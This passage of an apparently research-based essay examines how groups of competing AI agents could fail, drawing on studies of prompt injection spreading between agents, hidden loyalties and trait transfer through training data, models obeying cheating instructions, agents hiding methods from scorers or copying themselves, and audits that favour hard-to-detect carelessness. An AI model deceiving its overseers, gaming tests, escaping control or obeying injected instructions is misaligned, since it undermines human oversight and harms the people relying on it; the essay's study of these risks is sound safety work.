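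The Hugging Face incident is indirect evidence for this worry, because many of the agents tried to hide their methods from a scoring program. But developers can check models in ways that employers cannot check staff. They can rerun the same situation thousands of times with small changes, disguise a test as ordinary work, and often read the model's reasoning.

Harmful instructions can also spread through a group of agents. Agents read a lot of text in their work and can mistake an instruction in it for an order from their owner. If one agent passes the instruction on, the next may make the same mistake. People also pass on rumours and chain letters, but they act on them more slowly and differ more from one another.

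Suppose every misled agent writes to ten others. If 5% of those act on the message and pass it on, each misled agent misleads 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak stops after misleading about two agents in total. If 15% do, each misleads 1.5 others, and the tenth round alone misleads about 58 agents. But if half the agents run on a model that the message doesn't fool, the average falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. Having several model lineages is therefore an advantage, as long as one message can't fool them all.

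Shekkizhar and colleagues saw a mild version of this spread without any attacker. One agent's usual browser tool was switched off, so it reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages another way. The other agents accepted this and stopped trying.

### One flaw or hidden loyalty in every post

Suppose a government has 1,000 sensitive posts and fills them with people, each of whom has an independent 1% chance of secretly serving someone else. It should expect about ten disloyal officials, and the chance that all 1,000 are disloyal is effectively zero. If it instead fills the posts with copies of one model, which has a 1% chance of containing a hidden loyalty, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no official is disloyal and a 1% chance that all are.

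Governments can withstand a few spies among many officials by limiting what each official knows, requiring second signatures and employing internal investigators. These safeguards depend on most officials being honest, and they fail if the investigator has the same loyalty as the suspect. This could happen in an AI institution if its systems were trained to share a hidden loyalty, whether by the developer, an employee with access to the training, or an outsider who tampered with the data.

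The blog Planned Obsolescence describes how a government could come to depend on AI that is loyal to someone else. If criminals and hostile states use AI to find software flaws, commit fraud and fly drones, the police, auditors and the army will need AI to respond. The leading companies are only months apart, but if AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. The government might then depend on one company's model for its defence. If the company had trained that model to obey its chief executive, the post argues, the government would in effect be in the hands of foreign double agents.

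This argument is about a possible future, and it requires rapid progress, a lasting lead and a loyalty that nobody detects. The narrower claim that copies share their faults has much better support, from both the Hugging Face incident and the correlation studies. Copying also has a benefit, because a developer who finds a shared flaw can fix every copy at once, which no government can do with a thousand officials.

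### Nobody to refuse an illegal order

A person who wants to seize power illegally usually needs help from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse or talk. If each of 100 plotters had a 5% chance of reporting the plot, like the colluding agents in the earlier example, it would stay secret only 0.6% of the time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader with capable enough AI systems would not need staff who might refuse.

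For this to work, AI must be able to do the jobs of the people it replaces, and it must obey. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on obedience, though it involves a much smaller kind of wrongdoing. In the experiment's game, players see ten rolls of a die and earn a cent for each point they report, so they can make money by lying. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to do the reporting, then gave the instructions to other people and to AI models.

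In a dice game, some instructions asked the agent to cheat as much as possible. Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of these requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98%. About half of the human agents refused, although complying earned them money. In a second game, players could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, people followed about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, while AI followed roughly 60% in the tax game and 95% in the dice game.

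Reminders that dishonesty is wrong did little to stop the three newer models from cheating. In the dice game, only an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, made most of their answers honest. An owner who wants honest agents can add that ban, but an owner who wants them to cheat would leave it out.

The way people gave orders also affected how much they cheated. When they reported their own dice rolls, 95% were honest, but only about 15% chose honesty when they instead set a machine's dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A boss often has to tell a human subordinate explicitly to do something illegal, which is a small deterrent that disappears when the boss can give a machine a vague goal. But when people wrote instructions, they asked machines for no more cheating than they asked of other people in the dice game, and for only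 slightly more in the tax game.

The stakes were a few cents and the models are old, so we may learn little about a coup from these results. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes tests in which models received requests that plainly broke the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and the best refused more than 98%. The best included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cheated at dice 98% of the time. Refusal seems to depend heavily on whether the model recognises a request as seriously wrong.

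The paper calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, because the requests were obviously illegal and real ones may not be. A plotter could also divide the work so that no single request looks illegal, as happened by accident in Shen and colleagues' organisations. Human plotters hide their aims from subordinates too, but people talk at lunch and read the news, and they may work out what they are part of. An agent that exists for ten minutes to draw up a list of addresses has little chance of working that out.

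The deeper difference is who decides whether the staff will refuse. Whether an army will fire on a crowd depends on thousands of separate upbringings, which no general can change. Whoever controls an AI model can choose whether it is trained to refuse illegal orders or to carry them out. In principle, this could make AI staff refuse more reliably than people, who obeyed a quarter or more of the dishonest instructions in Köbis and colleagues' games. Planned Obsolescence proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with an outside party checking that they do. Without such a check, whoever controls the models could train them to stop refusing.

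### Members with nothing to lose

Much of the law works by threatening penalties. A person considering a fraud that would bring in £100,000 may decide against it if there is a 20% chance of a penalty as bad as losing £1 million, because the expected loss is £200,000. An AI agent that will stop running when its task ends has no savings, career or family to lose. Telling it about the penalty may change what it does, since models learn from human writing, but it doesn't bear the penalty.

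An AI agent also has no reputation in the usual sense. An agent that cheats today may not exist tomorrow, and a new one with a clean record can take its place. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident gave up their own tasks to get information for others, which few employees would do for strangers. Others protected their tasks carefully, so some agents do have interests that affect what they do, but courts and employers may not know how to threaten those interests.

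Agents' lack of personal stakes has advantages. An agent with no money of its own is hard to bribe, and one that doesn't fear dismissal could report its boss without hesitation. Giving agents a stake in their own survival might make punishment work, but it would also give them a reason to resist people who want to switch them off. For now, the natural target for punishment is the person or company behind the agent. That requires records of who authorised an action, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found that records often lose this information as work passes between agents. Beyond that finding, the case that personal stakes matter rests mostly on argument, because experiments with agents rarely include anything like a trial or a dismissal.

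### Traits that pass through training data

Apprentices pick up their teachers' habits, but people don't come to support a politician by copying out lists of numbers written by a supporter. An AI model can pick up such a preference by training on numbers written by another model that has it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated their experiments with small models that anyone can download.

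The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, actor or politician, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and trained a "student", which began as the same model, on 10,000 of these sequences. For comparison, they trained another student on numbers from a teacher with no such preference. Then they asked both students to name their favourite.

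In the most extreme case, a Qwen student trained on numbers written by a Trump-loving teacher named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the comparison student. The effect also appeared, more weakly, when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Looking at the data would not have revealed the teacher's preference. A simple program that tried to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing.

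The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals, and a few animals became less popular after training. Qwen was affected most, Google's Gemma less, and Ministral hardly at all. Nobody knows why Ministral was so little affected, but its result suggests that developers might be able to avoid the problem.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a similar test with agents, in which the trait was unsafe behaviour rather than a harmless preference for pandas. Depending on the set-up, a filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's examples. In the remaining examples, the teacher's visible choices were milder than an ordinary model's, so a student that simply imitated them should have become more cautious. The unsafe behaviour still passed to the student. However, the biased teacher wrote much shorter plans than the ordinary model,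 and a program could tell the two sets of data apart perfectly by style.

The danger to a distributed system depends on whether traits can pass between different models. Earlier experiments mostly found reliable transfer when teacher and student started from the same model, which would limit the problem to closely related models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang and Anand, 2026) found that transfer persisted across models with different random starting points, training text, sizes and designs, though its strength could change a great deal when the teacher and student swapped places. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that a teacher's general disposition, such as how much it prioritizes safety over completing tasks, can shift a student from another model family even when the student sees only correct answers to ordinary tasks.

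Ordinary writing can also carry a model's traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a teacher model could pass on a preference by paraphrasing text, even text that contradicted the preference. A company that buys training data from a model it doesn't control therefore can't ensure the data is safe just by reading it.

An AI reviewer bought from a rival firm may therefore have acquired some of the author's dispositions, as well as its mistakes, through training data. These experiments mostly transferred simple preferences between small models. They don't show that a hidden loyalty would survive the long training behind a commercial product, and later training might well remove it. But human officials don't acquire loyalties by copying someone's arithmetic homework, so the people vetting them don't have to check for this.

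### Human failures that AI may reduce

AI institutions could also avoid some human weaknesses. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a hypothetical Google in which AI does every job. Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. The copies plan each product, review each code change and answer each customer. Patel is only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

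Staff in a human firm have their own aims, which can conflict with the owner's. A manager, for example, may want a bigger department more than a better product. Economists call this conflict a principal–agent problem. Patel thinks it disappears inside the automated Google because every copy wants the same thing and has the judgement to pursue it.

Human firms also lose knowledge. The real Pichai sees summaries of what 200,000 employees are doing, and new staff need years to learn what retiring colleagues knew. In the essay, a central AI sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what each has learned. Finally, human firms decay. Patel cites Gwern's observation that a successful company can't reproduce itself or even preserve its culture, because it consists of people. An AI firm can save a team that works well and run it again unchanged, which also lets AI firms evolve in a way human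 firms can't.

The evidence on current agents supports only part of this. Copies have the same training but not the same information, and Shen and colleagues' organisations went wrong even though every agent ran on the same model. Patel would answer that future copies will share everything they learn. That might fix the problem of missing documents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, but it would also spread one copy's mistake, or one successful attack, to the whole firm. A team that never ages may also keep habits that no longer suit the world, as human firms often do until new people arrive.

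Removing conflict inside the firm also weakens a check on wrongdoing. An employee who cares about something other than the company's profits is a nuisance when the aim is selfish, but the same independence leads an accountant to report fraud. An owner can't easily remove the selfishness without also losing the accountant's willingness to report, so Patel's automated Google would have fewer whistleblowers as well as fewer lazy managers.

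Patel thinks one principal–agent problem would get worse. The AI managers would know everything that happens in the company, while shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". Shareholders currently get some help from employees who leave for competitors, complain to journalists or testify in court. Regulators and voters also learn about companies this way, and all three groups would lose these sources.

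Köbis and colleagues note that giving a job to a machine may leave more evidence than giving it to a person, which might help outsiders monitor an AI firm. The firm could in theory record every message, but shareholders would need their own AI to read the record. The record would also have to be readable, and Patel expects copies to exchange internal numerical representations directly instead of writing to one another in words. He suggests that firms may still prefer to make their AIs compress their thoughts into short messages, because that forces the AIs to find the important points, but the messages need not be in a human language. Owners who want to know what their company is doing would have to insist on readable records, even if that slows the company down.

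### Which failures a single AGI would share

Nearly all these failures could occur in a single centralised AGI, since its owner would probably run many copies. Some would be worst there, because no other lineage could expose a hidden loyalty, and a message that fools one copy may fool them all. Several separate lineages would help with both problems, provided the models hadn't learned from one another's outputs. Even then, Planned Obsolescence warns that the military AIs of two hostile countries, trained in broadly similar ways, might cooperate against both governments.

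A single AGI would have an advantage in ordinary coordination. If one agent can keep track of the whole job, it doesn't need to pass a rule through five colleagues or ask another firm for a missing file. Coordination is harder when agents have different owners, because each owner keeps its own records. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outsider who sees only the messages can't tell whether an agent that calls a document unavailable is mistaken or lying. They could settle the question because they had the records from both sides, whereas two companies in a dispute would each have only their own.

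## Could competition between AI units weed out the unsafe ones?

Competition might remove unsafe AI units, whether they are single agents, teams of agents or whole automated companies. When two companies can't establish whose agent lied, their customers may still leave the one whose work keeps going wrong. Similarly, if many units do similar work, owners can copy those that do well and close those that do badly. Nobody has to understand why a unit is unsafe, as long as unsafe units do worse on average. If this worked, it would favour distributed systems, because people who depend on a single AGI can't close it and switch to a rival.

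### Fast planning inside, slow tests outside

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives the theory behind this idea. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's question of why companies run themselves by giving orders if markets allocate resources so well. A cleaning contractor, for example, doesn't auction each day's work among its janitors. Gwern's answer is that a market compares the offers people bring to it, but someone has to think of those offers first. Computers have also made planning far more powerful, and large firms now routinely solve logistics problems with millions of variables.

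Planning is weak because managers aim at substitutes for what the firm needs. A manager may try to raise the number of daily users and succeed while the company loses money. Bankruptcy corrects this, but crudely. A company makes millions of decisions over many years, and the only feedback from bankruptcy is whether it survived. If it fails, nobody can be sure whether the cause was the accountant, the choice of city or a war abroad.

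Gwern therefore describes two levels of learning. The inner level is fast but may be biased. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it tests the result that ultimately matters, so it removes firms whose internal planning has gone wrong even if everyone inside believes it is going well. Gwern cites the Soviet Union as an economy that removed this outer check.

AI researchers have used the same arrangement. DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake. During matches, the agents learned from points for events such as capturing a flag, which gave them frequent feedback. But an agent could collect points while its team lost, so after each set of matches the training program replaced agents that had won less with slightly altered copies of those that had won more. The alterations also changed how many points each event earned an agent, so selecting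 for wins gradually made the points a better guide to winning.

Gwern also uses pain as an example. The surgeon Paul Brand gave patients who could no longer feel pain gloves and socks that sounded a warning when the wearer was about to get injured. The patients ignored the warnings. When Brand's devices gave electric shocks instead, patients switched them off, did the dangerous thing and switched them on again. An outer check on an AI unit has the same weakness if the unit can turn it off.

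### Why human firms don't evolve

Evolution by selection requires that members of a population differ, that some do better than others, and that the successful ones produce copies that resemble them. Gwern argues that companies meet only the first two conditions. They differ greatly in efficiency, and the worst go bankrupt, but they can't copy themselves, which is the point Patel's essay took from Gwern. If they could, the descendants of one very well-run firm from fifty years ago would by now have taken over every industry. Gwern thinks the average company is little more efficient than it was then, apart from gains due to new technology. Bankruptcy keeps firms from becoming hopeless but doesn't make them steadily better.

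An owner can copy AI workers exactly, and Gwern suggests that this may let companies start to evolve, with efficiency gains that quickly exceed all progress so far. Rounds of selection could also be much shorter, since an owner can close a team of agents in seconds, while the retailer Sears took decades to fail. But exact copying spreads any trait that helps a unit win, whether or not it is good for anyone else.

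### The Price equation

The biologist's tool for working out which traits will spread is the Price equation, which George Price derived around 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of a trait a unit has, and w is its fitness, or the number of units it leaves in the next round, counting itself if it survives. A bar marks an average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one round to the next, while Δz is the difference in the trait between a unit and its copies. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if units with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. E is an average over all units. The average trait changes for two reasons: some units leave more copies than others, and copies may differ from their originals.

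Suppose half the units are careful, meaning they check their work and keep to the rules even when this takes longer, and the other half are careless. Careful units leave 0.9 copies each on average, because faster rivals take some of their customers, and careless units leave 1.1. Let z be 1 for a careful unit and 0 for a careless one. The average of w × z is 0.45, and the average of w times the average of z is 1 × 0.5, so the covariance is −0.05. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero, and the careful share falls from 50% to 45% after one round and to about 12% after ten.

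Now suppose the units are human firms that copy badly. Each unit in the next round has only a 20% chance of keeping its parent's character, and otherwise takes after the whole population. The second term becomes +0.04, which cancels most of the first. The share of careful firms falls to 49% after one round and about 40% after ten. Bad copying therefore protects the public by slowing the spread of careless firms, but it also slows the spread of excellent ones. Moving to software removes both effects.

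An outside audit can reverse the decline. If it closes a fraction c of the careless units in each round, their fitness falls to 1.1 × (1 − c). The careful units' share grows only if this is below 0.9, so the audit must close more than 1 − 0.9/1.1, or about 18%, of the careless units every round.

| Careless units the audit closes each round | Careful share after one round | Careful share after ten rounds |
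|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 12% |
| 10% | 48% | 28% |
| 18.2% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 52% | 70% |
| 50% | 62% | 99% |

Even a mediocre audit can thus be enough, because its effects build up. But if it also closes 5% of the careful units by mistake, the share of careless units it must catch rises to 22%. Careful units may also turn careless when someone copies them, perhaps because an engineer deletes a slow safety step from the instructions. If 5% of them do so each round, an audit that catches 25% of the careless units can't hold the careful share at 70%, and that share settles at 40%.

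These results depend on how much of an advantage carelessness gives a unit. If careless units leave 1.01 copies and careful ones 0.99, an audit needs to catch only about 2% of careless units per round. Reducing that advantage can therefore work as well as improving audits.

### What selection can't remove

Selection can act only on traits that differ between units. If every unit runs on one model with a hidden dangerous goal, z is the same for all of them, the covariance is zero, and no number of rounds will remove the goal. Competition can still improve the units' instructions and tools. The proposal therefore needs several model lineages that differ in the trait that matters for safety.

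Selection also acts on what people measure. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* applies this reasoning to training, using the example of a coding agent rewarded for the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Such training will strengthen any way of thinking that raises the reward, including a habit of writing code that only looks good.

An audit can make concealment more common among competing units. Suppose 90% of units are careful, 9% are openly careless and 1% are careless in ways that are hard to spot, with the same fitness as before. Each round, an audit closes half of the openly careless units but only a tenth of the hidden ones. After ten rounds the openly careless units have almost vanished. The audit now catches 0.3% of all units per round, down from 4.6%, which looks like success. But the hidden ones have grown from 1% of the population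 to nearly 3%, and after fifty rounds they make up 57%. This can happen without any unit intending to deceive anyone, because the hidden ones are harder to catch.

Competition is poor at removing units that cause rare harms. Suppose each careless unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of causing a catastrophe, and the courts close any unit that does. This lowers the fitness of careless units from 1.1 to 1.0999, too little to offset their advantage. Yet in a population of 1,000 units that starts half careless, careless units get about 7,000 chances to cause a catastrophe over ten rounds, so the probability of at least one is about 50%. If the harm is irreversible, closing the unit afterwards comes too late.

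Selection is too slow even for common harms when they are discovered late. If a harm takes five rounds to discover, careless units make up 73% of the population by then. Gwern also notes that selection weakens if bankruptcy starts to depend on luck or government favour, because success is then weaker evidence about the firm.

Finally, the reliability of a verdict depends on who gives it. Bankruptcy is a reliable test of whether customers will pay, but many victims of a harmful product are not its customers. In Shen and colleagues' lending task, a bank that copied the unit with the best business score would have copied the one that targeted poorer households.

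Customers can also choose things that harm them. In AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, Drexler thinks that selection will mostly favour AI that pleases people, and he worries about what such AI could do to human judgement and independence. His example is social media, where algorithms held people's attention, as their owners had selected them to do, and contributed to addiction and polarisation. Removing products that customers dislike would not solve this.

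### Natural selection or domestication?

Selection might produce unsafe units as well as miss them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that it will, because competition will largely determine which AI systems spread, and natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. A system is "selfish" in this sense if it advances its own survival and spread with little regard for people, whether or not it has feelings.

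Hendrycks illustrates this with a hypothetical future in which companies give agents goals and limits on how to pursue them. One company tells its agents not to break the law, and a less responsible one tells them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they do better whenever breaking the law is profitable, even if they may seldom break it. Meanwhile, companies remove human checks that haven't caught anything for months, and competitors that keep them fall behind. Later, AI systems help design their successors, and those under the loosest control improve fastest. In this story, it isn't enough for one developer to build a safe AI, because less scrupulous systems outcompete it.

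The evidence that looser limits help AI units compete is mixed. Shen and colleagues found that AI organisations often gained business value at the expense of ethics, but telling agents to ignore ethics brought no matching gain in business value. An AI that breaks rules can also break its owner's rules, so owners have a reason to prefer one that follows them.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems vary, that some spread more than others and that new versions resemble old ones. The same is true of dogs, yet breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient by stopping aggressive dogs from reproducing. They argue that whether selfishness evolves depends on who controls reproduction. Selfishness is common in nature because wild animals that look after themselves leave more offspring. Under domestication, people decide which animals breed, and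 can choose traits that would be a disadvantage in the wild. People likewise decide which AI models to develop, release and withdraw.

They also think AI development differs from natural evolution because engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small random changes. Companies also copy ideas from their rivals, whereas in nature traits mostly pass from parent to offspring. Drexler similarly argues that training gives a model no built-in drive to preserve itself, because it adjusts the model's parameters to improve performance on tasks, and an individual copy's survival isn't part of that objective. The model may still imitate such a drive from human writing.

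Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for skill at killing. Both authors also agree that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they copied themselves and competed for computing power without human control.

Hendrycks had already objected to relying on breeders, on the grounds that an AI that understands how people choose could behave well until they have chosen it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the argument needs to explain. For natural selection to make AI systems selfish, they would have to become a little more deceptive in each generation without their developers reacting. That is a reasonable reply to an argument about how selfishness arises. It does less to show that selection would remove a dangerous AI, since,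 as they acknowledge, a model could acquire its motives in some other way. In the example of the imperfect audit, hidden carelessness also spread without any selfish motive.

### Breeders, ecosystems and the 2026 exchange

The dispute resumed in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a PNAS paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They think current research is moving toward AI that evolves in the wild, but they don't claim that this is already happening.

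They also doubt that breeding AI will keep it under control. Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, traits that didn't help them escape, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever can evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A system doesn't need human-level intelligence to do harm in this way, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of much cleverer animals.

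Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have become far better than any human player, and they are no harder to control. This is true, but a chess program can only play chess. General agents write code, find passwords and operate other computers, so their developers select for the same skills an escape would require. An agent might use those skills to break out in order to complete a task, even if it didn't care about its own survival.

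Müller and colleagues also object that domestication assumes central control. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify it, and many people may then choose which versions spread. A company might select for obedience, a social media platform for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacks. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders produced today's dogs and crops, and that people with many different aims are less likely to produce one dominant, selfish type of AI.

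Having many breeders makes it less likely that every AI will develop the same fault, but more likely that someone will breed a dangerous one, and for some dangers a single failure is enough. Boudry also argues that harm from such AI would come from human intentions, like the harm from cigarettes, and not from blind evolution. That distinction matters for deciding whom to blame or regulate, but much less for the victims.

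They also disagree about how close AI is to evolving without human control. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a new version and tests whether it is better. The agents can modify the system's own coding ability, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants. The system is therefore a good example of both the proposal to copy successful units and its main limitation, which is that the agents improve at whatever the tests measure.

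Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. This is the strongest objection to relying on breeders, because it applies even if nobody makes a mistake or intends harm. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to copy themselves. Given the possible damage, they wanted regulation before scientists settle the question.

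Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that judging AI only by its outward behaviour is risky, but notes that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an unsafe AI might endanger a country and a badly bred dog can't. Boudry also warns that excessive caution can kill. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of a risk of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots.

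Boudry mainly argues that today's AI has no goals of its own and that a model left without instructions would do nothing. The Hugging Face incident complicates this view, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. It doesn't fit Hendrycks's picture very well either, because some agents sacrificed their own chances to help others. So people can be wrong about what they have bred even if it has not evolved a drive to survive.

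Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that people should not release AI agents that replicate themselves. He still expects it to happen eventually, by accident or through malice, followed by a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. People would then need obedient AI to hunt down feral AI. Müller and colleagues think containment might fail, and the institute's news release reports that they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete". Such control is hard to reconcile with a world of many independent controllers, each free to copy whatever works.

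Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask how a regulator would know when a system has moved from one scenario to the other. They propose measurable thresholds and an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover both a model's abilities and the system around it. Under their proposal, a company that copies its best-performing agents every night might need closer supervision than one that runs the same agents without selecting among them.

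### Do customers reward safety?

The worked example assumed that careful units are at a disadvantage. If customers prefer them, their share grows even without an audit. With a fitness of 1.1 for careful units and 0.9 for careless ones, the careful share rises from 50% to 88% in ten rounds.

Boudry and Friederich think competition can weed out unsafe AI systems, and their best example is aviation. Airlines compete for passengers who want to arrive safely, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly legal settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The two also cite nuclear power, which is now among the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of electricity, although early critics expected competition to make it more dangerous.

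Customers achieved this with help from regulators who set standards, investigators who studied accidents, and engineers who understood the machines. Selection also works well in aviation because a crash is obvious, it usually kills the airline's own customers, and the industry survives to learn from it. AI lacks some of these advantages. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that its uses are so varied that regulators may not foresee how it will fail, and that engineers don't fully understand how it works. An engineered virus would also kill people who weren't customers of the company whose AI helped design it.

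Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, makes a different case for competition, arguing that pressure to release new models has given companies a strong reason to build better tools for aligning them. One such tool is Petri, in which an AI auditor leads a model through realistic situations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other misconduct. Another model scores the results. Misalignment scores fell substantially during 2025, and Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but not xAI.

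This is good evidence that companies under competitive pressure can make their models behave better on a test, since the models' abilities were rising at the same time. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement, because companies also have their own safety aims and regulators to satisfy. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed Petri as a measure that developers could steadily improve on. This made the tests useful, but it also means that developers are selecting for good scores. If a model can tell when Petri is questioning it, some of the improvement may be limited to its behaviour during tests.

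Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become more capable. Developers can partly check whether the trend is real by keeping some tests away from the people who train the model. If scores improve on the familiar tests but not on the held-back ones, the model has probably learned to pass the audit. Held-back tests lose their value once developers use them to choose between versions, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

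## What happened when AI agents were put under competition?

Researchers have begun to test these predictions on real models in small artificial markets and games. The experiments differ in how competition changes the agents. Under selection, which the last section described, the population changes even if no agent learns anything. Under self-revision, an agent rewrites its own instructions after seeing its results. Under competitive training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters to produce more of whatever won, which changes every copy made afterwards. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others. For example, an agent that revises its own strategy can work out what succeeds, while selection can spread a habit that nobody planned.

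### Selection among agents that don't know the rules

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of selection. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

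When an agent went bankrupt, the program deleted it and chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random. Claude then rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation" to create a replacement. Neither the agents nor the rewriter knew about the payments, and the agents had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't plan.

At the start, agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens. They lost a little over 200 units a round in either market, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in about five rounds. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in one market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the other. A neutral version, run for comparison, had no money and replaced two random agents each round. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

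| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No money, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market didn't penalize accuracy. The model needs to write out its working to multiply five-digit numbers, so short answers were usually wrong. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. By the end, prompts in the market that charged for tokens contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator", while prompts in the other market contained lines such as "Double-check your calculations". The agents told to be silent calculators stayed in business although their answers were useless.

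Sensible customers would stop paying for wrong sums, but people do pay for work they can't or don't check. Businesses also pay for tokens, which creates pressure to write less.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, though the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple tests). If it is real, Claude's rewriting tends to produce more careful prompts even without selection, an effect captured by the Price equation's second term. Rewriting might then account for about half of the improvement in the accuracy market, and the remaining improvement was statistically significant. The evidence for selection is stronger in the token market, where accuracy fell despite any such tendency.

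In eight of the ten token-market runs, selection also left only descendants of a single founding agent, which never happened in the neutral version. Competition can therefore reduce the diversity that AI systems need to catch one another's mistakes.

The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never interacted. It also didn't include a market that charged for both errors and tokens, which would be closer to what businesses face.

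### Selection and cooperation

Two years earlier, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) found that the effect of competition could depend on the model. Twelve agents started with ten units each and played 12 rounds in changing pairs. The donor in each pair chose how much to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. Everyone would get richer if everyone gave, but each agent would do better by keeping its own units while others gave. Donors could see how the recipient had treated its last partner, so they could reward generosity.

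After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this repeated for ten generations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of five runs. With GPT-4o it declined in all five, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it often grew for a while and then crashed. In the first generation, the three Claude groups where cooperation grew gave away 50% to 54% of their money, while the other two gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial giving must be above some threshold for cooperation to grow, but five runs are too few to establish one.

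In another version, donors could pay one unit to destroy two of the recipient's units. Groups of Claude agents did better with this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Groups of Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up much poorer. So a rule that helps agents running on one model can harm agents running on another.

These agents knew that the best half would survive, so the experiment mixes selection with planning. It also can't show how much selection contributed, because it had no neutral version for comparison. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so the models' habits when writing strategies could have produced much of the difference.

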